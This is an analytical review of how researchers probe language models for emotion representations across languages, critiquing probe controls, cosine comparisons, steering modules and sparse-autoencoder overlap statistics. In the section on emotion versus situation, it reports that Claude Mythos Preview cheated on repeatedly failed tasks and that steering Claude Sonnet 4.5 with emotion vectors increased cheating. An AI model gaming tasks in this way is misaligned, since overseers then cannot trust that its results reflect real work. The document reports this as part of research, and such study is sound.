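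Pimentel and colleagues suggest measuring how much information a model's hidden states add to a simpler description, such as a fixed vector for each word that ignores context. They tested this on part of speech in 11 languages, using multilingual BERT, a 2018 Google model. The hidden states gave more information than the word vectors in only five languages. The gain was 8.8% of the total uncertainty about part of speech in Korean, 4.4% in English and −4.2% in Turkish. A negative gain is impossible in theory, since the hidden states also identify the word, but it occurred because the probes had limited training data, as they do in every real emotion study. For grammatical relations between words, the gain was positive in all 11 languages but never much above 12%.

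Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the distinction between what a representation encodes and what a probe learns also holds in information-theoretic terms. They also showed that selectivity and Pimentel's gain are equivalent criteria for choosing a probe and have the same source of error. By their derivation, the estimate is accurate when the probe comes about equally close to the best possible predictions on the real task and on the control.

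Pimentel and colleagues accept that training could make information easier to extract without adding any. It is probably most useful to think of a linear emotion probe as measuring how easy emotion information is to extract. The model's next layer can do only limited computation, so it is more likely to be able to use information that a weighted sum can recover. Each study still needs to define "easy to extract."

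### Testing on new sources

Controls that use random labels or untrained models test a probe on the same kind of text it was trained on. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, show how much a probe's results can change when the text comes from a different source. They asked whether multilingual models represent a language learner's proficiency independently of the language. They used 6,049 learner essays from nine collections in seven languages, with each essay rated on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They trained five types of probe on hidden states from seven models, and a baseline classifier on only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

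In one test, they mixed all the collections and held out 20% of the essays, and in the other they held out a whole collection. They scored agreement with the ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, with large errors counting more than small ones.

| Test essays | Probes, average | Three-feature baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From collections used in training | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
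| From a new collection | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

The probes' advantage over three simple features shrank by about 70%. A researcher who looked only at the first row could easily have concluded that the models represent proficiency in a way common to seven languages.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suggest that the probes had learned to use language and topic as substitutes for proficiency. The collections make this easy. In the Italian collection, 96% of the essays are rated A2 or B1, so recognising Italian nearly rules out the other levels. In one of the two English collections, every writer answered the same question and all but one of the 488 essays are rated B1 or higher. On new collections, the probes' predictions also spread more evenly over the levels, as we would expect if their usual cues had stopped working.

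This evidence is indirect, since the researchers didn't measure how much the probes relied on language or topic. Five of the nine collections were each the only one in their language, so holding one of them out changed both the language and the source. Rating standards also differed. Some collections averaged three raters' scores, while another took each essay's level from the learner's course. The three-feature baseline, which doesn't use hidden states, lost accuracy too, so part of the drop must come from the essays or ratings. The failure was also only partial, since a linear probe on one model, E5-Large, scored 0.640 on familiar collections and 0.520 on new ones.

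It would be better to change one thing at a time when testing an emotion probe. A team could train a probe on English product reviews and test it on English letters before testing it on Spanish text. If accuracy drops from reviews to letters, a similar drop from English to Spanish wouldn't show that the two languages represent emotion differently.

### What an emotion probe might be reading

Emotion datasets offer a probe several substitutes for emotion. The examples below are hypothetical, and each control can be run within one language.

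| Possible cue | How it could come to match the label "anger" | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Most angry examples are about landlords or late deliveries | Test angry and calm sentences about the same topics |
| Genre | Angry examples come from reviews and calm ones from encyclopedias | Hold out a whole genre, and include both labels in each |
| Emoji and punctuation | Angry sentences end in scowling faces or rows of exclamation marks | Delete these marks, or swap them between labels |
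| Emotion words | The text contains "furious" | Test on anger expressed without such words, and on sentences such as "I'm not furious" |
| Translation artefacts | A translator renders many English expressions of anger with one Spanish word | Test on text first written in Spanish |

Translated pairs keep the topic and situation the same in both languages, but translation can reduce the variety of wording. If a translation program turns "livid", "fuming" and "seeing red" into the same Spanish word, a Spanish probe can reach 95% accuracy by detecting that word. It might then fail on the more varied ways Spanish speakers express anger. A team can use translations to compare languages and still check the Spanish probe on text originally written in Spanish.

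Whether an emotion word is a confound depends on the claim. A probe that responds to "furious" has detected something relevant to anger, and a model may use the word in the same way. The word is a confound if a team claims that the model infers anger from what happens to someone. Deleting every emotion word makes the test harder, but the probe may then rely on the next best cue. Swapping cues between the labels, as with the mismatched emoji earlier, is more informative.

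### Removing emotion directions from a model

None of these controls shows that the model uses the information a probe finds. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* tests this on two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. It projects the hidden state of each English tweet onto its eight emotion directions. A linear probe given only the eight resulting numbers distinguished positive from negative tweets with 88.66% accuracy on the smaller model and 90.70% on the larger. Accuracy was 53% and 54% with random directions, and 92% and 93% with the full hidden states.

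These probes predict whether a tweet is positive or negative. They could do so using only how pleasant each emotion is, without any information that separates anger from fear.

Next, the researchers asked the models to classify 600 tweets. As the models ran, the researchers removed the part of each token's hidden state that lay in the seven-dimensional subspace spanned by the eight directions. Accuracy fell by 9.33 points on the smaller model and 9.67 on the larger. Removing random seven-dimensional subspaces reduced accuracy by only 0.78 and 0.46 points.

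That comparison favours the emotion region, because removing it changes the hidden state much more. In the larger model, removing it eliminated 8.10% of the hidden state's squared length, against 0.35% for a random region. The researchers therefore scaled down the emotion removal for each tweet until the two changes were the same size. Most of the original effect then disappeared, and removing the emotion region lowered performance by 2.39 points more than removing a random one in the smaller model and 1.10 points more in the larger.

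The remaining effect is fairly well supported for the smaller model on tweets. For the larger model, whether the effect can be distinguished from zero depends on which of two corrections for multiple comparisons is used. On movie reviews, the extra losses were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction. The researchers call both analyses exploratory, partly because they had already inspected the tweets.

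The random regions are also a weak control, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others and a random region mostly contains directions that matter little. A stronger control would remove a region built from other properties of the text, such as topic. The emotion region also contains 57% to 59% of the direction that separates positive from negative tweets, so removing the region may harm classification just because it removes information about sentiment. The study therefore concludes that its results don't establish a "uniquely emotional mechanism".

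Two sets of emotion directions can support almost the same probe accuracy even when their pleasant-unpleasant axes differ greatly in orientation. The researchers made a cleaned version of the emotion directions by removing the main pattern of variation in neutral text. In the smaller model, this raised the cosine similarity between the pleasant-unpleasant axis and the sentiment direction for tweets from 0.076 to 0.717, but the accuracy of the eight-number probe only fell from 88.66% to 87.99%.

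### Emotions or the situations that cause them

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that an emotion vector may affect behaviour and still represent something other than an emotion. It discusses the emotion vectors that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and later applied to Claude Mythos Preview. The vectors come from stories, and desperate people in stories tend to be running out of options, so a vector built from those stories may represent the lack of options rather than desperation. Instructing the model not to name the emotion doesn't solve this, because the story still describes the situation.

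Peiris applies this to cases where Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task. The "desperate" vector became more active as the failures continued, then less active once the model found a way forward, even if that meant cheating. Anthropic takes this as a sign that negative emotion representations may drive the cheating. Peiris reads the vector as tracking whether the model has a viable option, which a shortcut provides.

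Peiris cites steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Adding the "desperate" vector made the model cheat more often, but its text showed no desperation. Subtracting the "calm" vector also increased cheating, this time with agitated text. Peiris argues that if desperation caused the cheating, amplifying it should produce visibly desperate text. That isn't a strong argument, because people can also act out of desperation while writing calmly. Peiris also notes that vectors for satisfaction became active as Mythos Preview presented an incorrect proof. But someone who wrongly believes a proof is correct may also be satisfied with it.

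The note proposes tests but reports no new experiment. Its alternative explanation is also quite flexible, since almost any change in an emotion vector can be described as a change of situation. But the confound is real, and a team can test for it by varying emotion and situation separately. For example, two characters could lose the same job, with one devastated and the other relieved. A probe that detects sadness should score the devastated character higher, while a probe that detects job loss should give both similar scores.

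Both English and Spanish have stories about bereavement and unfair dismissal. If both probes detect these situations rather than emotions, successful transfer between the languages could show that the model uses the same representation of dismissal in both, but it would not be evidence about anger.

### One label for many patterns

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about emotion in the brain. According to *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation*, meta-analyses had found no brain region that a single emotion activates both consistently and exclusively. Researchers therefore began training classifiers on activity across many regions. In *Discrete neural signatures of basic emotions* (2015), Saarimäki and colleagues scanned people while short films or mental imagery induced anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. Their classifier worked across people and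 from one induction method to the other. They concluded that each emotion has a specific neural signature, however it is induced.

In *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis Does Not Provide Evidence to Support the Existence of Basic Emotions*, Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett (2016) objected that a pattern which separates two emotion categories is a statistical summary of many varied cases. They argued that it isn't a fingerprint of the emotion, because it need not be present in every case.

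For example, suppose a model represents shouting anger as (1, 0, 0), cold anger as (0, 1, 0), quiet resentment as (0, 0, 1) and calm sentences as (0, 0, 0). A probe that adds the three numbers and outputs "anger" if the total exceeds 0.5 is always right. Its weights, (1, 1, 1), look like a single anger direction, but the three kinds of anger are at right angles to one another and none of them lies along it. A probe trained only on shouting and cold anger could have the weights (1, 1, 0), and it would label every resentful sentence calm.

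Holding out one kind of anger during training would reveal whether the probe relies on a mixture of patterns, which random labels, an untrained baseline and new sentences of the same three kinds would not. Saarimäki and colleagues' study included a test of this sort, transfer from films to imagery, so its result is stronger than ordinary held-out accuracy. The test doesn't fully answer Clark-Polner and colleagues, because films and imagery could each produce the same mixture of patterns.

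A later brain study, *Modality-specific brain representations during automatic processing of face, voice and body expressions*, looked for emotion representations common to faces, voices and body movements. Classifiers could identify the emotion from activity in an auditory region at better than chance, but the researchers found no evidence of a code common to the three types of stimulus. From this and a search of the whole brain, they rejected the idea that the brain represents basic emotions independently of the type of stimulus. Failing to find a shared code in brain scans is not enough to support that conclusion. But the case is close to that of two languages, because emotion could be decoded from the region's activity without any sign of a shared code.

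According to the study, earlier experiments that did report shared representations had asked participants to label the emotions. Asking a language model to name the emotion might similarly produce a shared representation of the answer that ordinary reading would not. Emotion studies should therefore test hidden states both with and without such a prompt.

Even a well-established classifier can respond to something other than what its name suggests. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* tested a brain decoder of negative emotion on 730 people. Its output rose as expected when they had an emotional reaction, but rose slightly further when they reinterpreted the situation, which should reduce negative emotion. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue more generally that decoding information from neural activity is not strong evidence that the activity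 represents it.

### The same results from shared and separate codes

If the English and Spanish probes pass all these tests, the results still don't distinguish a model that uses one number for emotion in both languages from the earlier two-number model that uses a different number for each.

In both models, each language's probe scores 100% on new sentences, whatever their topic or genre. When each topic is given a random label instead, the probe scores 50%, because the hidden states contain no information about topic. Its selectivity, the difference between these two scores, is therefore 50 points. If the model uses the number the probe reads to answer questions about emotion, deleting that number reduces the model's accuracy on those questions to 50%.

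The controls can therefore show that each probe detects real information about emotion in its own language. But each control compares English with English or Spanish with Spanish, so the controls can't show whether the two languages represent emotion in the same way.

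## The claim of a universal emotional subspace across five languages

In *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) compare how five models represent emotional text in several languages, a comparison that controls within one language leave out. The models were Ministral 8B and the base and instruction-tuned versions (the latter further trained to follow requests) of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2. In the abstract of the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, they conclude that the results indicate "a universal emotional subspace". Their claim is that the 50 directions spanning this subspace carry emotion regardless of language.

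### From rewritten sentences to an emotional subspace

The study starts with a synthetic English dataset that pairs neutral sentences with rewrites expressing a chosen emotion. It has nine labels: anger, disgust, envy, excitement, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. For each text, the researchers averaged the hidden states over all tokens. They then subtracted the overall average and applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the hidden states vary along them. The top 50 directions form the emotional subspace.

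This procedure never uses the emotion labels, so if the texts differed most in length, the first direction would track length. Reichman and colleagues reasoned that emotion is the main systematic difference among their texts, and then checked where the emotions fall. In Llama Base, happiness, excitement and surprise lie towards one end of the first direction, and anger and fear towards the other, so it seems to track something like pleasantness. The order of the emotions along it also changes little from layer to layer, with an average rank correlation of 0.87, but this was measured on English text and doesn't show whether the order holds in other languages.

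Differences in text length may also help separate the emotions in the synthetic texts. The researchers took each neuron's highest value anywhere in a text and measured how well it separated one emotion from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Llama Base, an average of 75% of the neurons in a layer scored above 0.9 for the six basic emotions, and for sadness the figure was 98%. The researchers conclude that the model spreads emotion widely over its neurons. But a neuron's highest value tends to rise with the length of the text, so if the sad rewrites were longer than the others, nearly all neurons would separate them. The paper lists average text lengths for each dataset but not for each emotion. Repeating the measurement with all texts cut to the same length would show whether length explains the result.

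The human-written text comes from eight datasets with emotion labels, in six languages (English, Spanish, German, Hindi, Italian and French). The paper reports five languages without explaining the count. Five would be right if the count leaves out English, the language of the synthetic sentences. One dataset, EmoEvent, has an English and a Spanish part, so the results cover nine sets of texts.

### The case for universality

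The researchers compared the synthetic texts with each of the nine sets at every layer and averaged the results over layers. The cosine column below gives the similarity between the average hidden states for the same emotion in the synthetic and human-written texts. Stress-1 measures how much distances differ between two spaces, where 0 is a perfect match. The next column gives the number of sets for which the paper reports very high distortion in some layers. The last two columns give the accuracy of linear probes on the full hidden states and within the 50 directions.

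| Model | Cosine | Stress-1 | Sets with high distortion | Probe, full | Probe, 50 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Base | 0.84 | 0.38 | 1 of 9 | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.93 | 0.46 | 4 of 9 | 43% | 37% |
| OLMo 2 Base | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0 of 9 | 45% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 0.90 | 0.56 | 9 of 9 | 46% | 36% |
| Ministral | 0.92 | 0.45 | 4 of 9 | 42% | 36% |

In OLMo 2 Instruct, an average of 49% of the layers were highly distorted. The researchers also trained a steering module to change which emotion a model assigns to a text. Llama assigned the target emotion to 8% of texts on average before steering and to 84% afterwards. The share after steering was 86% to 92% in Spanish, German, Italian and French, and 67% in Hindi.

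Together, these results are better evidence of a shared representation than two accurate probes. A subspace built from synthetic English sentences aligns with text as different from them as German plays of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The plays contain no hashtags or emoji, so these can't explain a match between the plays and tweets, though they might explain one between two collections of tweets. Cosines, distances, probes and steering are also quite different measurements, so a flaw in one need not affect the others.

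Reichman and colleagues argue that emotions lie in similar directions across datasets, but they accept that the distances between emotions can be warped. They call the emotion spaces of Llama Instruct and Ministral only "partially universal". Some distorted distances therefore don't refute their claim, which depends mostly on whether the directions agree.

### High cosines from a common mean

Average hidden states can have a high cosine for reasons unrelated to emotion. Suppose the average for fear is (3, 1, 0) in the synthetic texts and (3, 0, 1) in the Hindi ones. The first number is something that all texts have in common, and the other two numbers hold the emotion. The cosine is

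(3×3 + 1×0 + 0×1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.9

which looks like strong agreement. But if we subtract the common part, (3, 0, 0), from both, we are left with (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their cosine is 0, so the two languages' fear vectors are unrelated. Even opposite emotions hardly lower the original figure. The averages (3, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 0) have a cosine of 0.8.

More generally, if the emotion parts have length 1 and are at right angles to each other and to a common part of length M, the cosine is M² / (M² + 1). A common part 2.3 to 3.6 times as long as the emotion parts would therefore produce the study's whole range of cosines, from 0.84 to 0.93, even if the emotion parts were unrelated.

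Whether this happened depends on what the researchers subtracted before computing the cosines. They centred the synthetic hidden states before the decomposition, but don't mention centring the averages for the cosine comparison. If they subtracted the synthetic mean from both sets, the synthetic averages would no longer contain the common part, and cosines around 0.9 would be impressive. If they compared the raw averages, the cosines would mean very little.

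The paper also reports cosines only between matching emotions, such as synthetic fear and Hindi fear, and not between mismatched ones, such as synthetic fear and Hindi happiness. If matching pairs averaged 0.9 and mismatched pairs 0.2, the emotions would clearly correspond. If mismatched pairs averaged 0.89, nearly all of the similarity would come from what the texts have in common regardless of emotion. Checking this needs no new data, because it uses the same averages as the reported cosines.

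Other researchers have also needed such baselines. Park added versions with randomly chosen and shuffled vectors after criticism of a study of how language models arrange concepts. The concern there was the reverse, that the vectors might be nearly perpendicular only because most vectors in a high-dimensional space are. The random baseline counted against that explanation. Developers of synthetic speech use cosines to judge whether a generated voice carries the intended emotion, but *The False Resonance* finds emotion embeddings unsuitable for such comparisons despite their high classification accuracy.

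The results for OLMo 2 Instruct look like the effect of a large common part. Its average cosine is 0.90, yet its distances are so disordered that Reichman and colleagues call the emotion spaces of the different datasets "essentially mutually unintelligible". They explain the contrast by saying that cosines measure overall alignment while the distance measures detect finer deviations. That may be right, but a common mean would also give all five models high cosines whether or not their emotions corresponded, and would explain why the cosines vary so little between models whose other results differ so much.

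Even if the cosines do reflect emotion, the study never compares Hindi directly with German, because each cosine compares a dataset with the synthetic English texts. Two vectors that each have a cosine of 0.84 with a third can have a cosine as low as 2 × 0.84² − 1 = 0.41 with each other. If both cosines with the third are 0.93, the lowest possible value is 0.73.

### What a fitted map can absorb

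The researchers also used linear regression to map the synthetic emotion space onto the space for each human-written dataset. Regression finds the matrix that brings one set of points as close as possible to the other. If the Hindi emotions were a rotated copy of the English ones, like the compass in the constructed models, regression would undo the rotation and hide the mismatch.

A flexible enough map can even match unrelated arrangements. In 50 dimensions, the matrix has 50 × 50 = 2,500 adjustable entries. If the points were the averages for nine emotions, they would impose only 9 × 50 = 450 conditions, so some matrix would almost always fit them exactly, even if someone shuffled the Hindi labels and matched fear with happiness. The study's errors are above zero, so the researchers presumably fitted more points or restricted the map, but the paper doesn't specify which.

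The average squared errors range from 0.91 for Llama Instruct to 1.87 for OLMo 2 Base. They are hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the emotions are. An error of 1 is small if the emotions lie 10 units apart but unacceptably large if they lie 1 unit apart. The errors also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 5.34 for OLMo 2 Base.

The paper also reports the map's Frobenius norm, a measure of its size equal to the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The models' averages lie between 7.60 and 8.68. If the map acts on 50 dimensions, a map that leaves every point in place has a norm of √50, or about 7.07, and so does any rotation. The norm therefore can't show whether the emotions already pointed the same way before the fit.

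A fair test would be to fit the map on six emotions and check whether it also maps the other three correctly, much as Gaber and colleagues tested their mapping on held-out tokens. Success would show that a simple rule relates the two arrangements, but not that the model has a single emotion representation.

### Distances between emotions

Comparing distances requires no fitted map, so it is a more demanding test of geometry, but it also cannot detect rotation. Stress-1 is the typical mismatch between corresponding distances, divided by the typical distance. Llama Base has the best average, 0.38, which means its distances are typically off by more than a third, while those of OLMo 2 Base are off by two thirds. Researchers usually want a value below 0.2 in plots with two or three dimensions, but Reichman and colleagues rightly note that there is no accepted threshold for spaces as large as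 these.

The study also reports the average ratio between corresponding distances, where 1 is ideal. Llama Base scores 0.97, but the average can be close to 1 even when individual distances change a lot. For example, it would be exactly 1 if half of the distances shrank to 0.5 times their length and the other half grew to 1.5 times. A companion measure, σ-distortion, measures this variation. It is usually defined as the average squared deviation of the ratios from their mean, after scaling the mean to 1, which gives 0.25 in this example. The study's average σ-distortion is about 0.2 for both Llama models and Ministral, and 0.37 for OLMo 2 Base. The Llama and Ministral averages leave out datasets with very high distortion, and OLMo 2 Instruct has no average because all of its datasets have very high distortion.

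For comparison, the researchers ran Llama Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of maths word problems that should have little emotional structure. The average distance ratio was 29, far worse than any value the paper reports for emotional text in that model. However, for the four emotional sets with very high distortion, the paper gives the percentage of affected layers instead of the ratios, so readers can't tell whether distortion was worse for the maths problems than for those sets. A ratio also becomes very large when the distance in its denominator is close to zero, so a few pairs of nearly identical points may explain some of the extreme values.

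The contrast mostly disappears on Stress-1, which the paper reports for every set. The maths problems scored 0.52, the German plays 0.51, the Italian comments 0.49, and a set of English news headlines 0.60. By this measure, the maths problems fit the emotional subspace better than headlines that people had labelled for emotion. A more informative baseline would keep the emotional texts and shuffle their labels, since this removes the emotion while leaving the language and genre unchanged.

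One comparison of distances does support Reichman and colleagues. EmoEvent contains English and Spanish tweets collected around events, so comparing the two sets comes closest to changing only the language. For Llama Base, Stress-1 was 0.36 for the English tweets and 0.38 for the Spanish ones. In the other four models, the two differed by 0 to 0.07. By contrast, Stress-1 ranged from 0.40 to 0.60 among the English sets in Llama Instruct, so the kind of text seems to matter more than whether it is in English or Spanish. However, the English and Spanish tweets could get the same score while departing from the synthetic arrangement in different ways. Comparing them directly would show whether they do.

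### Probe accuracy by language

The averages over datasets hide large differences between them. The third column below gives the range of probe accuracy across the five models, and the last gives the percentage of texts for which Llama reported the target emotion before and after steering.

| Language | Texts | Probe accuracy | Llama, steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Reddit comments (GoEmotions) | 40–52% | 4 → 67% |
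| English | Tweets (CARER) | 35–65% | 10 → 86% |
| English | News headlines (SemEval) | 46–61% | 10 → 92% |
| English | Tweets (EmoEvent) | 11% in four models, 55% in one | 11 → 87% |
| Spanish | Tweets (EmoEvent) | 11% in four models, 50% in one | 9 → 89% |
| German | Plays | 29–45% | 5 → 86% |
| Hindi | Short stories | 36–55% | 7 → 67% |
| Italian | YouTube and Facebook comments | 46–66% | 10 → 88% |
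| French | Journalism and encyclopedia texts for children | 39–62% | 8 → 92% |

Guessing among nine equally common labels would be right 11% of the time, so most of these probes seem to do far better than chance. But the datasets use different label schemes; GoEmotions, for example, has nearly three times as many categories as the synthetic set. The results don't include chance levels or the share of each label, so the probe with the lowest German score, 29%, might have reached it just by guessing one common label.

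The Spanish results come entirely from EmoEvent, where probes for four of the five models score 11%, the same as guessing. They also score 11% on the English half of the dataset, so Spanish can't be the cause. Such uniform scores look more like a mistake in processing the dataset's labels than a fact about the models. Excluding EmoEvent for those four models would raise their averages from 42–46% to 51–56%, but the only remaining probe evidence for Spanish would be Llama Base's 50% accuracy.

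The study has only one dataset each for German, Hindi, Italian and French, and each is from a different genre. An apparent difference between languages may therefore be a difference between sources, as with Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan's learner essays. The variety of genres does strengthen the case for a shared subspace, since a shared style can't explain success on all of them. Reichman and colleagues argue from this variety that the subspace must capture emotional content, but very different genres can still share topics, such as deaths and funerals.

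How much the accuracies say about sharing depends on which texts the researchers used to train the probes. The paper describes "linear probes trained on activations projected into the synthetic emotional latent space", which then predict the emotions of human-written text. This has two possible meanings:

- They trained one probe on the synthetic English texts and applied it unchanged to Hindi, German and the rest. The accuracies would then measure transfer, and scores well above chance would be evidence of a shared readout.
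- They projected the Hindi texts onto the 50 directions, trained a probe on some of them and tested it on others. The accuracies would then be within-language accuracies.

The paper refers to "cross-domain probe accuracy", which suggests a transfer test. But it doesn't describe how the researchers divided the data into training and test sets, so we can't confirm from the accuracy figures alone that they ran one.

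If the second reading is correct, the 50 directions need a baseline of their own. Restricting the probes to them lowers average accuracy by between 3 and 11 percentage points, depending on the model. A random set of 50 directions might preserve a fair amount of information too, because hidden states spread most kinds of information over many directions. An emotional subspace should clearly beat random directions, as the eight emotion directions did in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*

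Across the five models in the table, higher probe accuracy also does not go with a more consistent arrangement of emotions, a distinction the paper draws less sharply. OLMo 2 Instruct has the highest probe accuracy on full hidden states, 46%, yet the researchers call its emotion spaces mutually unintelligible. Llama Base has the lowest Stress-1, but its accuracy is 42%.

### What the steering module learned

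To steer the model, the researchers trained a small neural network for each target emotion instead of adding a fixed emotion vector. At selected layers, the network takes the hidden state's position in the emotional subspace, computes a shift and adds that shift to the hidden state. Training rewards the network for making the target emotion word the model's most likely answer when a prompt asks for the emotion. It also penalises the network for changing the final hidden state too much, which is meant to preserve the meaning of the text.

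The jump from 8% to 84% shows that small changes computed within the subspace can control the model's answer in six languages. But a network trained to produce the word "sad" may learn to do so without using whatever the model uses to recognise sadness in a Hindi story.

Several of the paper's tests make this a serious possibility. With the standard settings, steering made Llama report fear in only 33% of Hindi texts. Doubling the margin by which the training objective requires the target word to beat the other emotions raised this to 100%. The model and its representation of fear were the same in both cases, so the success rate depends heavily on the margin used in training. When the researchers removed the steering module's nonlinear step, the success rate fell from nearly 100% to 26% for sadness in French and from 33% to 1% for fear in Hindi. If moving the hidden state along a single fear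 direction were enough, a linear module should have worked.

The success rate also varied erratically with the number of directions used. Using only the top two gave rates of at least 99.8% on all three combinations of emotion and dataset tested, while using 15 gave rates between 18% and 31%. If the emotional subspace were stable, we wouldn't expect 13 extra directions to do so much harm. Difficulties in training the network might explain the drop.

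OLMo 2 improved the most of the three models, from 11% to 88%. Reichman and colleagues find this notable, given how badly the instruction-tuned OLMo did on the distance measures. The steering and distance results therefore don't support each other in the way the case for universality requires.

A control modeled on Hewitt and Liang's random labels would train the same network to make the model answer with an arbitrary word, such as "Tuesday". If this also worked in 84% of texts, the original figure would mostly measure the network's power. A second useful test would train a module on English text alone and apply it unchanged to Hindi. The paper describes the prompts and target emotions used in training but doesn't name a language, and only a module trained without Hindi would show that the same change to the hidden state works in both languages.

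### The strongest claim the results support

In Llama 3.1 Base, linear probes can recover some information about emotion from texts in all six languages, unless common labels account for the scores. The same holds for the other four models in every language except Spanish, where the probes are at chance. Some of this information appears to lie within 50 directions derived from synthetic English sentences, and a trained network can use those directions to change the emotion a model reports in each language. In Llama 3.1 Base, English and Spanish tweets also fit the arrangement of emotions from the synthetic sentences about equally well.

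On this evidence, emotion can be decoded in several languages, with some signs that emotions relate to one another in similar ways across them. If the probes were trained only on the synthetic English texts, the result would also show a shared readout, meaning that the same probes work across languages. To show that emotions point in the same directions across languages, the cosines would need to be computed after removing the vectors' common component, and they would need to be clearly lower for mismatched emotions than for matching ones.

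## Emotion words in English, Chinese and Korean

Every comparison so far depends on a label such as "disgust" naming the same emotion in both languages. A probe learns to detect whatever its labels are applied to, so if Chinese annotators apply their word for disgust to a different set of feelings than English annotators do, two accurate probes detect different things. This mismatch can make a shared representation look like two separate ones, and very broad labels can make separate representations look shared.

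### A set of features for each language

In their study of English and Chinese, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, started from single words. They ran the words through two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, and analysed the hidden states with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a hidden state h into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild h:

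h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_L f_L

Each f is a fixed vector called a feature, and its z measures how active that feature is on a given text. Researchers hope each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as mourning or French text, whereas a single number in the hidden state usually responds to many. The autoencoder for Gemma's layer 9 has 16,384 features.

Wu and colleagues took 26 emotion categories from psychological research, including awe, boredom and nostalgia, and chose one label word per language for each. They collected related words from a project in which people name three associations for each word they see. For each emotion, they kept up to ten words whose features were most similar to the label word's. That emotion's set included every feature active on any of these words. They pooled the 26 sets in each language into an "emotion space", which had 8,249 features in English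 and 7,947 in Chinese.

Each space therefore contains about half the dictionary. A feature is included if it is active on just one of up to 260 words, even if it is equally active on "table". "Features that emotion words activate" would be a safer description than "features for emotion".

Some of the Chinese label words also differ in meaning from the English ones. For "disgust" the researchers used 厌烦, which is closer to being fed up. For "entrapment" they used 陷阱, which means a trap or pitfall, so people may have associated it more with hunting or fraud than with a feeling. For "awe" they used 敬重, which means deep respect. The English and Chinese feature sets for disgust could differ because of the label alone, even if the model represented disgust identically in both languages.

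### How much overlap to expect by chance

The two spaces share 5,662 features, which is 71% of the Chinese one. That sounds like a lot, but two sets that each cover half a dictionary must overlap heavily. If the sets were independent random draws, the expected overlap would be

8,249 × 7,947 / 16,384 ≈ 4,001

The actual overlap is 1.4 times the 4,001 expected from independent draws. Random variation can't explain the difference, since independent draws would rarely differ from 4,001 by more than about 100. The same calculation for the later layers gives larger ratios, although the overlaps are smaller.

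| Gemma layer | English features | Chinese features | Shared | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8,249 | 7,947 | 5,662 | 4,001 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4,595 | 3,789 | 2,899 | 1,063 | 2.7 |
| 31 | 2,437 | 1,252 | 754 | 186 | 4.0 |

The result depends on the size of the dictionary. Wu and colleagues also used a wider autoencoder at layer 9, where the spaces had 17,252 and 17,899 features and shared 6,854. They give the dictionary size as 131,072 features in their methods section, which makes the overlap expected by chance 2,356. But they label it "32k" in their table of counts, and with 32,768 features the expected overlap would be 9,424, which is more than the observed 6,854. The methods section is probably right, because the main text gives the same size.

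Real features also violate the assumption of independence. Some are active on many kinds of words. A feature that responds to 2% of all words, whatever their meaning, has a 99.5% chance of responding to at least one in a list of 260, so it will almost certainly be in both spaces. Other features may respond only to computer code or long passages and never to a single word. At layer 9, 5,850 features are in neither space. If 4,806 of them could never respond to a single word, the dictionary would effectively have 11,578 features, and the expected overlap would be 5,662, exactly what Wu and colleagues found. Features for Chinese characters or English spelling reduce the overlap, because they can belong to only one space.

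A matched control would avoid these guesses by repeating the procedure with 26 categories unrelated to emotion, such as furniture and weather, using words of similar frequency and length. If English and Chinese furniture words shared about as many features as the emotion words do, the overlap would show that the model handles word meanings in general similarly in the two languages, not just emotion words.

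A second control, which needs no new data, is to compare the English set for fear with the Chinese set for joy. The English and Chinese sets for the same emotion share 485 features on average, compared with about 105 expected by chance. Some of the 485 will respond to almost any emotion word, and this control would show how many.

### Predicting how people rate words

Wu and colleagues next tested whether the shared features carry information about emotion. They used existing ratings of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words for valence (how pleasant a word is) and arousal (how calming or agitating it is). They trained a model that combines many decision trees to predict the ratings, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual ratings.

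The shared features predicted ratings significantly better than the features in neither space, and about as well as the whole dictionary. Predictions were better for valence than for arousal, and better within a language than across languages. The paper plots the correlations as bars without giving their values, so the sizes of these differences are hard to judge.

The comparison leaves out features in only one language's space. Layer 9 has 2,587 English-only and 2,285 Chinese-only features. If the English-only features predicted English ratings as well as the shared ones do, being shared would have little to do with encoding emotion. The features in neither space are a weak baseline, because the researchers defined them as features that don't activate on emotion words.

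The cross-language predictions are better evidence. The researchers trained a readout on English ratings and applied it unchanged to Chinese words, and vice versa, which tests whether the two languages share a readout. The predictions succeeded in both directions. But Peiris's objection applies here too, because features for unpleasant situations, such as funerals, could produce the same success.

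The paper's three-dimensional maps, in which words cluster by emotion, are weaker evidence than they look, because the method that produced them was trained to pull words with the same emotion label together. It did not use the valence and arousal ratings, so the correlations between those ratings and the maps' axes are less circular, but separating words for joy from words for fear will also tend to sort them by pleasantness. The researchers also trained a separate map for each language, so similar maps could come from unrelated representations.

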